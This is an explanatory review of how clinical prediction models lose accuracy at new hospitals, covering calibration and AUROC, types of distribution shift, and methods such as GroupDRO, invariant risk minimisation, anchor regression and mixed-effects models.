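# Adapting clinical prediction models to new hospitals: methods, local data needs and privacy limits

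## Why does a prediction model get worse at a new hospital?

A clinical prediction model is a statistical formula or computer program that estimates the probability that a patient has a disease or will have an event such as death in hospital, acute kidney injury or sepsis (organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection). The inputs come from the patient's record and include age, sex, vital signs such as heart rate and blood pressure, laboratory results, treatments and, in some models, the text of clinical notes. The output is usually a risk between 0 and 100%. A simple model may be a logistic regression with a dozen inputs. Others are ensembles of decision trees or neural networks with hundreds of inputs, and some calculate a new score for every patient every 15 minutes.

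Developers fit a clinical prediction model to data from past patients whose outcomes are known. A hospital that supplied this data is a source hospital, and a new hospital where doctors want to use the model is a target hospital. Models often predict less well at the target than at the source, and researchers have proposed many ways to prevent or correct this without retraining the whole model. Which of these can work depends on how the two hospitals differ and what data the target hospital can supply.

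### How to tell whether a model works

A model can rank patients well and still get their risks badly wrong, so no single score is enough to judge it. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) compares 32 performance measures using ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. The test data came from 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour.

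The usual measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For ADNEX, it is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen woman with a malignant tumour a higher risk than a randomly chosen woman with a benign one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. ADNEX scored 0.91. AUROC depends only on the order of the risks, so dividing every ADNEX risk by 100 would leave it at 0.91, even though no patient's predicted risk would then exceed 1%.

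Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed outcome rates. Among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 in every 100 should turn out to have the condition. The crudest check divides the number of observed cases by the number that the predicted risks add up to. For ADNEX this ratio was 1.23, so the women had 23% more malignant tumours than the model implied, despite the excellent ranking. A finer check fits a small regression to the model's own output:

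log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds of the predicted risk

The number b is the calibration slope, which is ideally 1. If it is below 1, the predictions are too extreme, meaning too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. The calibration intercept is the value of a when the analyst fixes b at 1. An intercept above 0 means the predicted risks are too low on average, and one below 0 means they are too high. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93, which is about right, and an intercept of 0.81, so its predicted risks were again too low.

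Doctors act on a predicted risk only when it crosses a decision threshold. A common threshold for ADNEX is 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one that a patient with cancer needed. At that threshold, the model flagged 578 women, of whom 414 had a malignant tumour, a positive predictive value of 72%. It flagged 414 of the 434 malignant tumours, a sensitivity of 95%, and left 296 of the 460 benign tumours unflagged, a specificity of 64%.

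The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) summarizes positive predictive value ("precision") and sensitivity ("recall") across all possible thresholds. Many machine learning researchers prefer it for rare outcomes. However, random guessing gives an AUPRC roughly equal to the outcome rate, so a score of 0.30 is about what chance would give where 30% of patients die, but about ten times that level where 3% die. Van Calster and colleagues advise against AUPRC partly for this reason. A difference in AUPRC between two hospitals may reflect their outcome rates, so it helps to check those first.

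### Four kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the source and target hospitals in patients, outcome rates, measurements or the link between them. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard notation, in which X is the inputs and Y is the outcome. In this notation, each kind of shift changes a different part of the joint distribution of X and Y.

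Patient mix is the most visible difference between hospitals. The distribution of the predictors X changes, while patients with the same X keep the same risk. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) gives examples from a database of US intensive care units, where one hospital has younger patients and more African American patients than average, and another has older patients. A model fitted at the first hospital has little data for predicting the risk of an 85-year-old at the second. Patient mix can also lower AUROC even when every predicted risk is correct, because similar patients are harder to rank. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a test of 104 cardiovascular models whose median AUROC fell from 0.76 in the original data to 0.64 in new data. After adjustment for patient characteristics, the median in new data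 was 0.68. About a third of the loss therefore came from more uniform patients, and changing the models would not recover it.

Outcome rates differ too, sometimes between hospitals that treat the same disease. In an ovarian tumour study that the same paper describes, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, against 10% elsewhere. In the pure form of this shift, patients with the condition look the same at both hospitals and there are simply more or fewer of them. The effect on alerts is large. Suppose an alert has 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and each hospital has 1,000 patients:

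| | 10% have the condition | 2% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts (80% of them) | 80 | 16 |
| Patients without the condition | 900 | 980 |
| False alerts (10% of them) | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 80 of 170, or 47% | 16 of 114, or 14% |

Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC are the same in both columns, but a nurse at the second hospital would answer six false alarms for every real case. The predicted risks would also be too high there, which the hospital can correct with simple arithmetic if it can estimate its own outcome rate.

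A less obvious cause is that the new hospital may measure patients differently. Similar patients can have different numbers in their records because the hospital uses another brand of monitor or asks patients their weight instead of weighing them. Differences between scanners can have a large effect. Van Calster and colleagues describe a neural network that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When its testers compared only fracture and non-fracture patients who were alike in age, sex and similar traits, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched patients on scanner model, order priority and other details of hospital routine, it fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing.

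Missing data can also make a model less useful at a new hospital. Epic Systems, the largest supplier of hospital record software in the US, sells a sepsis model whose scores are unreliable in the first hour of care if no blood count has come back. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) excluded 10% of sepsis cases at one health system and 30% at another for this reason. Because laboratories differ in speed, the same software covers different shares of sepsis patients at different hospitals.

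The last kind of shift, and the hardest to repair, is a change in the link between findings and outcome, so that two patients with identical records have different risks at the two hospitals. Treatment policy can cause this. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (Londschien, Burger and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Doctors prescribe them to very ill patients, so their use is associated with death, but the strength of that association depends on how readily a hospital prescribes them. Testing habits can also cause this shift. If doctors at one hospital measure lactate (a blood marker of poor circulation) only when they are worried, having a result at all is a warning sign there, but not at a hospital that measures lactate in everyone on admission.

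Leaving testing patterns out of a model may make it less robust when those patterns change. In *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) trained models on weekday admissions to intensive care and tested them on weekend admissions, when staff order tests differently. A network that explicitly modelled the timing and choice of tests maintained its performance better than models that ignored them. This result is at most suggestive for a move to another hospital, which is a larger change than the one from weekdays to weekends at a single hospital.

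Hospitals usually differ in several of these ways at once, and Butler and colleagues warn that different causes can produce the same statistical pattern. They imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Investigators see that the inputs have a different distribution, so they retrain the model with more weight on patients from the first hospital who resemble those at the second, the standard fix for a changed patient mix. This doesn't help, because the difference comes from the monitoring equipment and the right fix is to calibrate the monitors.

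### How large the losses are

Much of the evidence comes from four public collections of de-identified intensive care records. MIMIC covers one Boston hospital, and its latest version, as Londschien and colleagues processed it, has 94,000 stays from 2008 to 2022. eICU covers 208 US hospitals, with about 200,000 stays from 2014 and 2015. HiRID covers one Swiss centre, with about 34,000 stays, and AmsterdamUMCdb covers one Dutch centre, with about 23,000.

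In an early large study using the eICU database, *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022) began with 70,126 stays at 179 hospitals after exclusions, but tested models between only the ten largest hospitals, each with at least 1,631 stays. At each hospital, they fitted a logistic regression that predicted death in hospital from 14 facts about the first 24 hours, mainly vital signs and laboratory values. They then applied each model at the other nine hospitals and repeated this on 100 random subsamples. The generalisation gap is the model's score at the target hospital minus its score on held-out patients at the source hospital.

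AUROC fell by a median of 0.018, which is small, but the results varied widely, with the middle half ranging from a loss of 0.065 to a gain of 0.032. Calibration was worse, with a median slope of 0.85 at the target and a median loss in slope of 0.074, so most models gave risks that were too extreme. Models from the hospital with the most stays, which also had an unusually low death rate, lost a median of 0.087 in AUROC and 0.312 in slope. Some of this variation must be noise, because the held-out group at each source hospital was a tenth of 1,631 stays, which would include about 6 to 15 deaths at typical death rates.

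Singh and colleagues found that the distribution of the inputs differed significantly between every pair of hospitals. Using an algorithm that infers causal paths from data, they traced the differences to a limited set of variables (age, race, three of the six vital signs and three of the six laboratory values). The other vital signs and laboratory values shifted as a consequence of these. Region, number of beds and teaching status explained part of the variation, but much of it remained unexplained. The overall size of the shift correlated only weakly with the loss of accuracy, so it would be hard to predict how badly a model will do by comparing two hospitals' records. The share of deaths that a model missed differed by a median of 9 percentage points between racial minority patients and other patients, and neither AUROC nor calibration slope predicted where that difference would be large.

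When the researchers grouped hospitals into four US regions, the median AUROC gap fell to 0.001. They also increased the training sample from 1,631 stays to 5,000, so the improvement may be due as much to the larger sample as to the variety of hospitals.

Other studies found a larger typical loss. Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues (2023), in *Generalisability of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU*, reviewed 355 intensive care models and found that researchers had tested only 39 of them at a hospital outside the training data. AUROC fell by 0.037 on average, and by more than 0.05 in 39% of cases. Sun (2022), in *Machine Learning–Based Prediction Models for Different Clinical Risks in Different Hospitals*, reports a larger drop at three German hospitals, where models for delirium, sepsis and kidney injury averaged an AUROC of 0.94 at the hospital where they were trained and 0.86 at another.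 This result calls for some caution because Sun works for the company whose product builds a separate model for each hospital. But the models also used diagnosis codes and terms from clinical notes, which may well reflect local habits more than 14 measurements do.

At a new hospital, a model's calibration (how closely its predicted risks match actual outcomes) tends to worsen more than its ability to rank patients by risk. Van Calster and colleagues (2023) describe a COVID-19 mortality model that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. Its pooled AUROC, which measures ranking, was a respectable 0.77. But overall, only 65 patients died for every 100 deaths the model predicted, and in a new group of patients that figure could plausibly be anywhere from 23 to 189.

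Commercial models already in use also perform unevenly across hospitals. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis model. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled independent results from 11 sites and found an AUROC of 0.65. Across nine hospitals in one network, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72.

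The second version is better. Wong and colleagues evaluated it on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. To make the results comparable, they set the alert threshold at each site so that the model detected 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUROC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
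| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Of the four sites, MetroHealth had the highest AUROC, yet its alerts were right less often than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common there. AUROC does not itself depend on the outcome rate, so something else must explain why it was higher where sepsis was rarer. The most likely explanation is patient mix. At Emory and MetroHealth, most sepsis cases began in the emergency department, and these are easier to predict than sepsis that develops in patients already in hospital with complicated illnesses. All four sites had also fine-tuned the model on their own past patients before switching it on. The differences in the table therefore remained after local adaptation, and the study does not show how the untuned model would have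 performed.

### What the target hospital can supply

The methods for closing these gaps fall into an order according to how much the target hospital contributes.

Domain generalisation is the extreme case in which the new hospital contributes no data. Developers train a model on several source hospitals and try to make it work at a hospital they have never seen. They have to assume that the new hospital will differ from the source hospitals in roughly the way those differ from one another, and they cannot check this without data from the new hospital.

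The target hospital may have patient records without outcomes. Records accumulate from the first day, but outcomes take longer. Nobody can check a 48-hour forecast of kidney injury until the 48 hours have passed, and a sepsis label requires someone to combine cultures, antibiotic orders and organ function scores. Adjusting a model using records without outcomes is called unsupervised domain adaptation. These records can show that the patient mix is different or that staff seldom order a certain test. They cannot by themselves show whether the link between findings and outcome has changed, since two hospitals could have identical records and different death rates. Even estimating the outcome rate requires assuming that patients with the condition look alike at both hospitals.

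Supervised adaptation uses data from patients at the new hospital whose outcomes are known. It ranges from recalibration, which corrects the model's predicted risks without changing its internal parameters, to fine-tuning, which continues training some or all of those parameters on the new hospital's data. A hospital also needs known outcomes to measure the model's AUROC and calibration on its own patients, but collecting enough of them is difficult. Van Calster and colleagues cite a common rule of thumb that testing a model requires at least 100 to 200 patients in the rarer outcome group. If 2% of patients have the condition, that means 5,000 to 10,000 patients before any adaptation begins.

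## How can a model be trained for hospitals it has never seen?

Researchers usually state the goal of domain generalisation, where the new hospital supplies no data, as a worst case. The loss is a number that grows as predictions get worse. For a yes-or-no outcome, it is normally the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. A patient who dies after a predicted risk of 10% adds 2.30 to the loss, and one who survives adds 0.11. The goal is the model with the lowest value of

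maximum, over all hospitals, of the average loss at that hospital

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) defines the problem this way, and *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) uses the same definition for clinical data. Nobody can calculate this maximum, because it covers hospitals that have supplied no data. Each method therefore replaces it with a quantity developers can calculate from the source hospitals' data, and each replacement relies on a guess about how the new hospital will differ.

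The baseline is pooled training, which minimises the average loss over the combined data of all source hospitals. The average can weight each patient or each hospital equally, and the choice matters when hospitals differ in size. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues, 2023) studied 311,400 intensive care stays from four databases. If these stays were simply pooled, 59% would come from the eICU database and 7% from the Amsterdam database.

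A model trained on pooled data uses any pattern that lowers the average loss, including patterns that will not hold elsewhere. Arjovsky and colleagues show this with a cause, an outcome and a consequence of the outcome. In a hospital, the cause might be organ damage from an infection, and the consequence might be the tests that staff order as the patient gets worse. The outcome equals the cause plus noise, and the consequence equals the outcome plus a little more noise. When the noise added to the cause has a variance of 10, the best regression gives the cause a weight of 0.09 and the consequence a weight of 0.91. When the variance is 20, the weights are 0.05 and 0.95. A pooled model therefore relies almost entirely on which tests staff order, and it fails at a hospital where staff order tests differently.

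A regression on the cause alone has the same best weight, 1, at every hospital, but it is much less accurate at the source hospitals. With a variance of 10, its mean squared error there is 10, compared with 0.91 for the regression that uses both inputs. Protecting against the worst case can therefore sacrifice a lot of accuracy if the new hospital turns out to be much like the old ones.

### Comparing the losses at the source hospitals

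Group distributionally robust optimisation (GroupDRO) trains a model to minimise the loss at whichever source hospital has the highest loss. If a new hospital's patients are a mixture of the source hospitals' patients, its loss is a weighted average of the source hospitals' losses, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. For example, if two source hospitals have losses of 0.30 and 0.50, a new hospital with half its patients from each population has a loss of 0.40. If a new hospital's patients are not such a mixture, its loss can be higher than at any source hospital.

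GroupDRO can also have little effect on large neural networks, because they can fit their training data almost perfectly. The loss is then close to zero at every source hospital, so minimising the maximum loss is little different from minimising the average. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found that GroupDRO needs strong regularisation, meaning limits on how closely the network can fit the training data. In a test on photographs of faces, GroupDRO and pooled training both had 41% accuracy on the worst group under standard settings. With a much stronger penalty on large parameters, GroupDRO reached 87% and pooled training 38%. These groups were all in the training data, so the test does not show how well GroupDRO works on a new group.

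Variance risk extrapolation (VREx) goes further and pushes the source hospitals' losses towards equality. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, define its objective as

sum of the hospital losses + β × variance of the hospital losses

where β is a number that the developer chooses. With β at 0, this is pooled training with some weighting of hospitals. An invented example with three candidate models and two source hospitals shows how the objectives differ:

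| | Loss at hospital 1 | Loss at hospital 2 | Average | Highest | VREx objective, β = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.20 | 0.60 | **0.40** | 0.60 | 2.80 |
| Model B | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.425 | **0.50** | 1.13 |
| Model C | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | **1.04** |

Pooled training selects model A, GroupDRO selects B, and VREx selects C, even though B performs better than C at both hospitals. The argument for C is that a model whose loss differs between source hospitals probably relies on something that differs between them, and that difference may be larger at the next hospital. GroupDRO is designed only for mixtures of the source hospitals, whereas VREx is designed for more extreme differences in the same direction.

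This argument holds only if outcomes are about equally predictable everywhere. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that VREx cannot distinguish a hospital where the model is bad from one where outcomes are harder to predict. It can make the losses equal by making predictions worse at the easier hospital. This problem is serious in intensive care, where death rates can differ widely. In the data of Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues, 5.5% of eligible eICU patients died in intensive care, compared with 15.8% in Amsterdam. A model that gave every patient the local death rate would have a loss of 0.21 in eICU and 0.44 in Amsterdam. That gap comes from the difference in death rates, not from unstable patterns.

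Krueger and colleagues prove that equal losses can identify the true causes of an outcome in a linear system. Their proof requires the data to include all the causes and three distinct interventions on every input. A model with 14 inputs would require 42 interventions, each setting one input to a chosen value, and hospitals do not differ from one another in this way.

### Constraining what the network passes on

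CORAL (correlation alignment) works inside a neural network. Researchers often divide such a network into a featuriser, which turns the patient's record into a list of internal numbers (features), and a classifier, which turns the features into a risk. Sun and Saenko (2016) designed the method in *Deep CORAL* to adapt a model to unlabelled data from the target site, but developers can also apply it between source hospitals.

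In the version that Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues used, each training step takes a batch of patients from every source hospital and calculates each hospital's feature means, along with the covariances, which describe how the features vary together. For each pair of hospitals, the penalty adds the distance between their means and the distance between their covariances. Training lowers the prediction loss and this penalty together, so the network learns features with similar distributions across the source hospitals.

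Aligning features across hospitals helps if the differences between hospitals are irrelevant to the outcome, as when two monitors give different readings for the same blood pressure. It can do harm if the patients really differ. Amsterdam's patients died nearly three times as often as eICU's, so features that predict death should have different averages there. If a linear classifier receives features with equal means, its average log-odds will be the same at both hospitals, even though their death rates differ. Arjovsky and colleagues make the same objection more generally, noting that even the true cause of an outcome can be more common in one place than another.

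Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) allows the distribution of features to differ between hospitals but requires the link between features and outcome to stay the same. Arjovsky and colleagues minimise the sum of the hospital losses, subject to the constraint that a single classifier is the best possible one for those features at every source hospital. If one feature records whether staff ordered a lactate test, the best classifier gives it a large weight at a hospital that tests selectively and none at a hospital that tests everyone. No single classifier is best at both, so the featuriser has to leave that information out.

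Checking this condition exactly would require solving a separate optimisation problem for each hospital at every step. The practical version, IRMv1, multiplies the model's output by a number w, fixed at 1, and measures how fast each hospital's loss would change if w moved. The penalty is the square of that rate. If the output is the log-odds of the outcome, raising w makes the predictions more extreme and lowering it makes them less extreme. The penalty is therefore zero when neither change would reduce the loss at any source hospital. This is almost the same as requiring a calibration slope of 1 at every source hospital.

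IRM helps little when hospitals differ only in patient mix, because a model that uses the whole record already meets IRM's condition. Krueger and colleagues therefore expect no improvement over pooled training for this kind of shift.

### Why invariant risk minimisation can fail with few hospitals

Even when the link between findings and outcome does change, IRM may not remove the unstable features. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse a simple model in which some features have the same relationship with the outcome everywhere and others have a relationship that depends on the hospital. They assume unlimited patients at each hospital, so sampling error plays no part. For linear models, the result depends on a count:

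- If there are more source hospitals than unstable features, the best solution under IRM's condition uses only the stable features.
- If there are as many unstable features as source hospitals, or more, the best solution uses unstable features, and its training loss is lower than that of the ideal stable model.

Each hospital added to the training data rules out one more way of combining unstable features into one that looks stable. For example, suppose lactate tests and vasopressor use have associations with death of strength 3 and 1 at hospital A, and of strength 1 and 3 at hospital B. Neither feature is stable, but their sum has a strength of 4 at both hospitals, so IRM treats the sum as stable. At a hospital where both strengths are 1, the sum has a strength of only 2, and the model's predictions are too extreme. If that hospital had been in the training data, no combination of the two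 features would have looked stable.

In practice, there may be far more unstable inputs than hospitals. Londschien and colleagues used 100 to 200 inputs for each prediction task and treated each database as one environment, which gave them at most six environments for most of their training. Nobody knows how many of those inputs are unstable, so developers can't check beforehand whether they have enough environments. Treating each of eICU's 208 hospitals as a separate environment would give them a better chance of having enough.

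For non-linear models, training on more hospitals may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that has a penalty close to zero and behaves like the ideal stable model on almost all the training patients. At hospitals that are sufficiently different, however, it behaves like a model trained on pooled data. When there are many unstable features, telling the constructed model from the ideal one would take an exponentially large number of patients. The proof extends to VREx and similar objectives. It shows that such a model exists and scores well, but not that training will find it. Still, invariant risk minimization then offers no guarantee at hospitals that differ enough from the training hospitals, which is the case Arjovsky and colleagues designed it for.

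*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) shows that the method's practical version can miss stable relationships even in very simple problems with unlimited data, and can then do worse than pooled training. The practical version is also extremely sensitive to which samples are in the training set, which is a particular concern for rare outcomes such as sepsis.

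### Rehearsing the move to a new hospital

Meta-learning for domain generalisation (MLDG) imitates deployment during training. Li and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Generalize*, proposed it as a procedure that works with any type of network. As *Sequential Learning for Domain Generalization* (2020) describes, each training step has the following parts:

1. Choose one source hospital at random as a pretend target, and pool the others.
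2. Calculate how the parameters should change to lower the loss F on the pooled hospitals.
3. Make that change on a trial basis.
4. Measure the loss G at the pretend target after the trial change.
5. Update the real parameters to lower both F and the G from step 4.

If θ stands for the parameters, F′ for the gradient (the direction in which F rises fastest) and α for the size of the trial step, the objective is

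F(θ) + β × G(θ − αF′(θ))

For a small trial step, G(θ − αF′) is approximately G(θ) − α × (F′ · G′), where F′ · G′ is the dot product of the two gradients. *Domain Generalization with Pseudo-Domain Label for Face Anti-Spoofing* (2021) uses this approximation to explain what MLDG does. The dot product is large when the same parameter change lowers the loss at both the pooled hospitals and the pretend target, and negative when a change that lowers one loss raises the other. MLDG therefore favours parameters from which the same next step lowers both losses.

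Training that simulates a move to a new hospital is useful only if the real move resembles the simulated ones. With three source hospitals, the network is trained on just three simulated moves, and if all three hospitals treat adults, none of those moves would closely resemble a move to a children's hospital.

### Anchor regression

Anchor regression uses a more limited idea of stability, and in return has a precise guarantee. It penalises a model that predicts too high on average at one hospital and too low at another. The starting point is the residual, the observed outcome minus the prediction. For a discrete anchor such as the hospital's identity, Londschien and colleagues write the loss as a sum over hospitals of

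sum of squared residuals + (γ − 1) × (sum of residuals)² / n

where n is the number of patients at the hospital and γ (gamma) sets the strength of the penalty. The sum of the residuals is n times their mean, so the second term equals (γ − 1) × n × (mean residual)². For a hospital with 100 patients, a mean residual of 0.2 and a γ of 5, it is 4 × 100 × 0.04 = 16.

Squared error already contains some of this. The sum of squared residuals splits into the spread of the residuals around the hospital's mean, plus n × (mean residual)². Adding the penalty gives

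spread within the hospital + γ × n × (mean residual)²

If the spread in the example is 100, ordinary regression has a loss of 100 + 4 = 104, and anchor regression has a loss of 100 + 5 × 4 = 120. Anchor regression is the same as ordinary least squares when γ is 1, and it ignores differences in level between hospitals when γ is 0. As γ grows without limit, it approaches instrumental variables regression, a technique from economics for estimating causal effects.

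Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) prove in *Anchor regression* that the anchor loss equals the worst squared error over a set of possible new environments. These environments differ from the average in the same directions as the source hospitals do, by up to √γ times as much. For example, a γ of 5 covers differences up to 2.24 times as large.

They illustrate this with one input, one outcome and a hidden factor that affects both, such as severity of illness. A rise of 1 in the input truly raises the outcome by 1. One source environment shifts the input up by 1 and the other shifts it down by 1. Ordinary regression gives the input a coefficient of 1.67, because the input partly stands in for the hidden factor. The mean squared errors below follow from their equations:

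| Method | Coefficient | No shift | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2.24 | Shift of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression (γ = 1) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 3.67 | 5.44 | 14.33 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 5) | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.10 | 4.43 | 6.06 |
| Causal coefficient (γ unlimited) | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Ordinary regression works best of the three for shifts below about 1.5, anchor regression with γ at 5 for shifts between about 1.5 and 3.5, and the causal coefficient for larger shifts. The causal coefficient doesn't get worse as the shift grows, but it gives up a lot of accuracy to protect against shifts that may never happen.

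The guarantee assumes that relationships are linear and that each hospital shifts variables up or down by fixed amounts. This covers monitors that all read 5 points too high, but not a drug whose effect on survival differs between hospitals. The anchor must also be exogenous, meaning nothing else in the system influences it. Hospital identity may not meet this condition when doctors send the sickest patients to a specialist centre.

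A very large γ does not always recover the causal coefficients either. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) gives an example with two environments where anchor regression fails to recover them when the anchor is the environment's identity. This can happen because the penalty concerns only one average per hospital, and many different models can get a few averages right. The guarantee about prediction error does not depend on recovering the causal coefficients.

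Londschien and colleagues extended the method to boosted trees, a type of model that adds up hundreds of small decision trees. In ordinary boosting for a numerical outcome, each new tree is fitted to the residuals that the earlier trees left. In anchor boosting, the target for each patient is instead

patient's residual + (γ − 1) × mean residual at the patient's hospital

Suppose a patient has a residual of −0.1, so the current prediction is slightly too high, but the hospital's mean residual is 0.2. With γ at 5, the target is −0.1 + 4 × 0.2 = 0.7, so the algorithm fits the next tree to raise the prediction. The hospital's name is not an input, so the tree can only account for the difference through clinical inputs. The algorithm then chooses the values at the ends of the tree's branches to minimise the full anchor loss, adds a tenth of the tree's output to the model and repeats the process.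 For yes-or-no outcomes, it replaces the residual with a similar quantity from a probit model, which is similar to logistic regression.

The extension is fast, taking 30 to 60 seconds for 1,000 trees and a million observations on a 32-core machine, but the √γ guarantee does not apply to trees. Choosing γ is hard even for linear models, because the developer has to guess how different the new hospital will be. When Londschien and colleagues chose γ by leaving out one source database at a time, they usually got a value between 1 and 4, which was too small for the most unusual hospitals. In the linear version, the best γ also fell about tenfold when they made the ordinary regularisation ten times stronger.

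### Mixed-effects models

A simpler option comes from standard statistics. A linear mixed-effects model gives each source hospital its own adjustment, called a random effect:

outcome = shared formula + hospital's adjustment + patient's own variation

In the basic mixed model, each hospital's adjustment raises or lowers all its predictions by the same amount. A new hospital's adjustment is unknown, so the model sets it to zero and uses only the shared formula. An ordinary linear regression on the pooled data has a formula of the same form, so the mixed model has no obvious advantage at a new hospital.

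Zhang, Do and Lee (2026), in *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models*, answer this by dividing the expected squared error at a new hospital into three parts:

error in estimating the shared formula + variation between hospitals + variation between patients

Variation between hospitals adds prediction error because the new hospital's adjustment is unknown, and variation between patients adds error because no model predicts individuals perfectly. Both are the same for ordinary regression and the mixed model, so only the error in the formula shared by all hospitals can differ. Ordinary regression treats 20 patients at one hospital as 20 independent pieces of evidence, although they all share that hospital's adjustment. The mixed model accounts for this by giving more weight to comparisons between patients at the same hospital, where the adjustment cancels out.

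Mixed models improve most on ordinary regression when data are scarce. In a simulation with 10 predictors and 50 patients spread evenly over 10 hospitals, the mean squared error was 6.72 for ordinary regression and 5.82 for the mixed model, an average reduction of 12.5%. The variation between hospitals was 4 and the variation between patients was 1, so no model could get below about 5. The mixed model therefore removed roughly half of the avoidable error. With 1,000 patients in the same 10 hospitals, the reduction was only 0.7%. In simulations with 200 patients, the reduction rose from 1.1% with 3 predictors to 16.7% with 50.

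The simulations also show that it is better to add hospitals than to add patients at the same hospitals:

| Training data | Mean squared error of the mixed model |
|---|---|
| 200 patients in 10 hospitals | 5.47 |
| 1,000 patients in 10 hospitals | 5.45 |
| 1,000 patients in 50 hospitals | 5.05 |

Increasing the number of patients fivefold in the same 10 hospitals barely reduced the prediction error, because the shared formula needs an estimate of the average hospital and 10 hospitals provide only 10 examples. With a variance of 4 between hospitals, the error in that average is about 4/10 = 0.4, however many patients each hospital has. Adding 0.4 to the minimum error of 5 gives 5.4, close to the simulated result. With 50 hospitals, the error in the average is about 4/50 = 0.08.

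Zhang, Do and Lee then tested the method on eICU, predicting the logarithm of the length of stay in intensive care. They ranked 206 hospitals by how far their average length of stay was from the overall average. The 20 hospitals furthest from the average, with 626 stays, became the test set, and the next 10, with 813 stays, became the training set. The mixed model reduced the squared error from 0.560 to 0.532, or 5.0%, and was better in all ten repetitions. The repetitions were not independent, because they used overlapping training data and the same test hospitals.

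Zhang, Do and Lee call this a stress test because they chose hospitals where they expected the method to help. They used under 3% of the 53,561 available stays. A developer with the whole database would probably gain much less from the method, judging by the simulations with more data. The results apply only to numerical outcomes. For yes-or-no outcomes such as death, they cite one earlier study in which mixed and ordinary logistic models ranked patients about equally well at new hospitals, and another in which the mixed models were better calibrated.

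### What the source hospitals must supply

All these methods need data from several hospitals on patients with known outcomes, and a label showing which hospital each patient came from. CORAL's penalty does not use outcomes, but the prediction loss that goes with it does. The hospital label is needed only during training, so a doctor at the new hospital can use the model without it.

Most of the methods also have a setting, such as β or γ, that developers must choose without data from the new hospital. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for this choice. Developers can test each setting on held-out patients from the training hospitals, but a setting that works well there may not suit a different hospital. They can instead reserve one hospital for choosing the setting, but this leaves one fewer to train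 on. The choice can determine whether a method appears to work. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues note that, on a popular artificial test with coloured digits, most of the gains over pooled training disappeared once researchers stopped using the test data to choose the settings.

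## Does special training beat simply pooling data from many hospitals?

In most tests on real hospital data, models given special training have ranked patients no better than models trained in the ordinary way on pooled data from the same source hospitals. Gains appear mostly where pooled training fails badly, and a method that helps at one target hospital often does harm at another. The value of a reported gain depends on which data researchers tune on and what they compare the result with.

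### What a fair test needs

Researchers who choose a method's settings by their scores on the target hospital's patients are using outcomes that a developer would not have. The best score is also likely to be too high by chance. Suppose ten settings all have a true AUROC of 0.80, and each measured score contains a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best of the ten will score about 0.815 on average. If pooled training also has a true AUROC of 0.80, the method will seem to beat it by about 0.015 even though the two are equally good.

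Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues avoided this by tuning every method twice, once on held-out patients from the training sites and once on a separate site. If a target hospital has patients with known outcomes, it could use them for tuning, but the method should then be compared with a pooled model fine-tuned on the same patients.

A model's score at the source is a poor baseline for judging its score at the target, because some hospitals' patients are easier to rank by risk. Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues trained a sepsis model on eICU that had an AUROC of 0.749 on eICU and 0.769 on MIMIC. Although it scored higher on MIMIC, it was well short of the 0.824 reached by a model trained on MIMIC itself.

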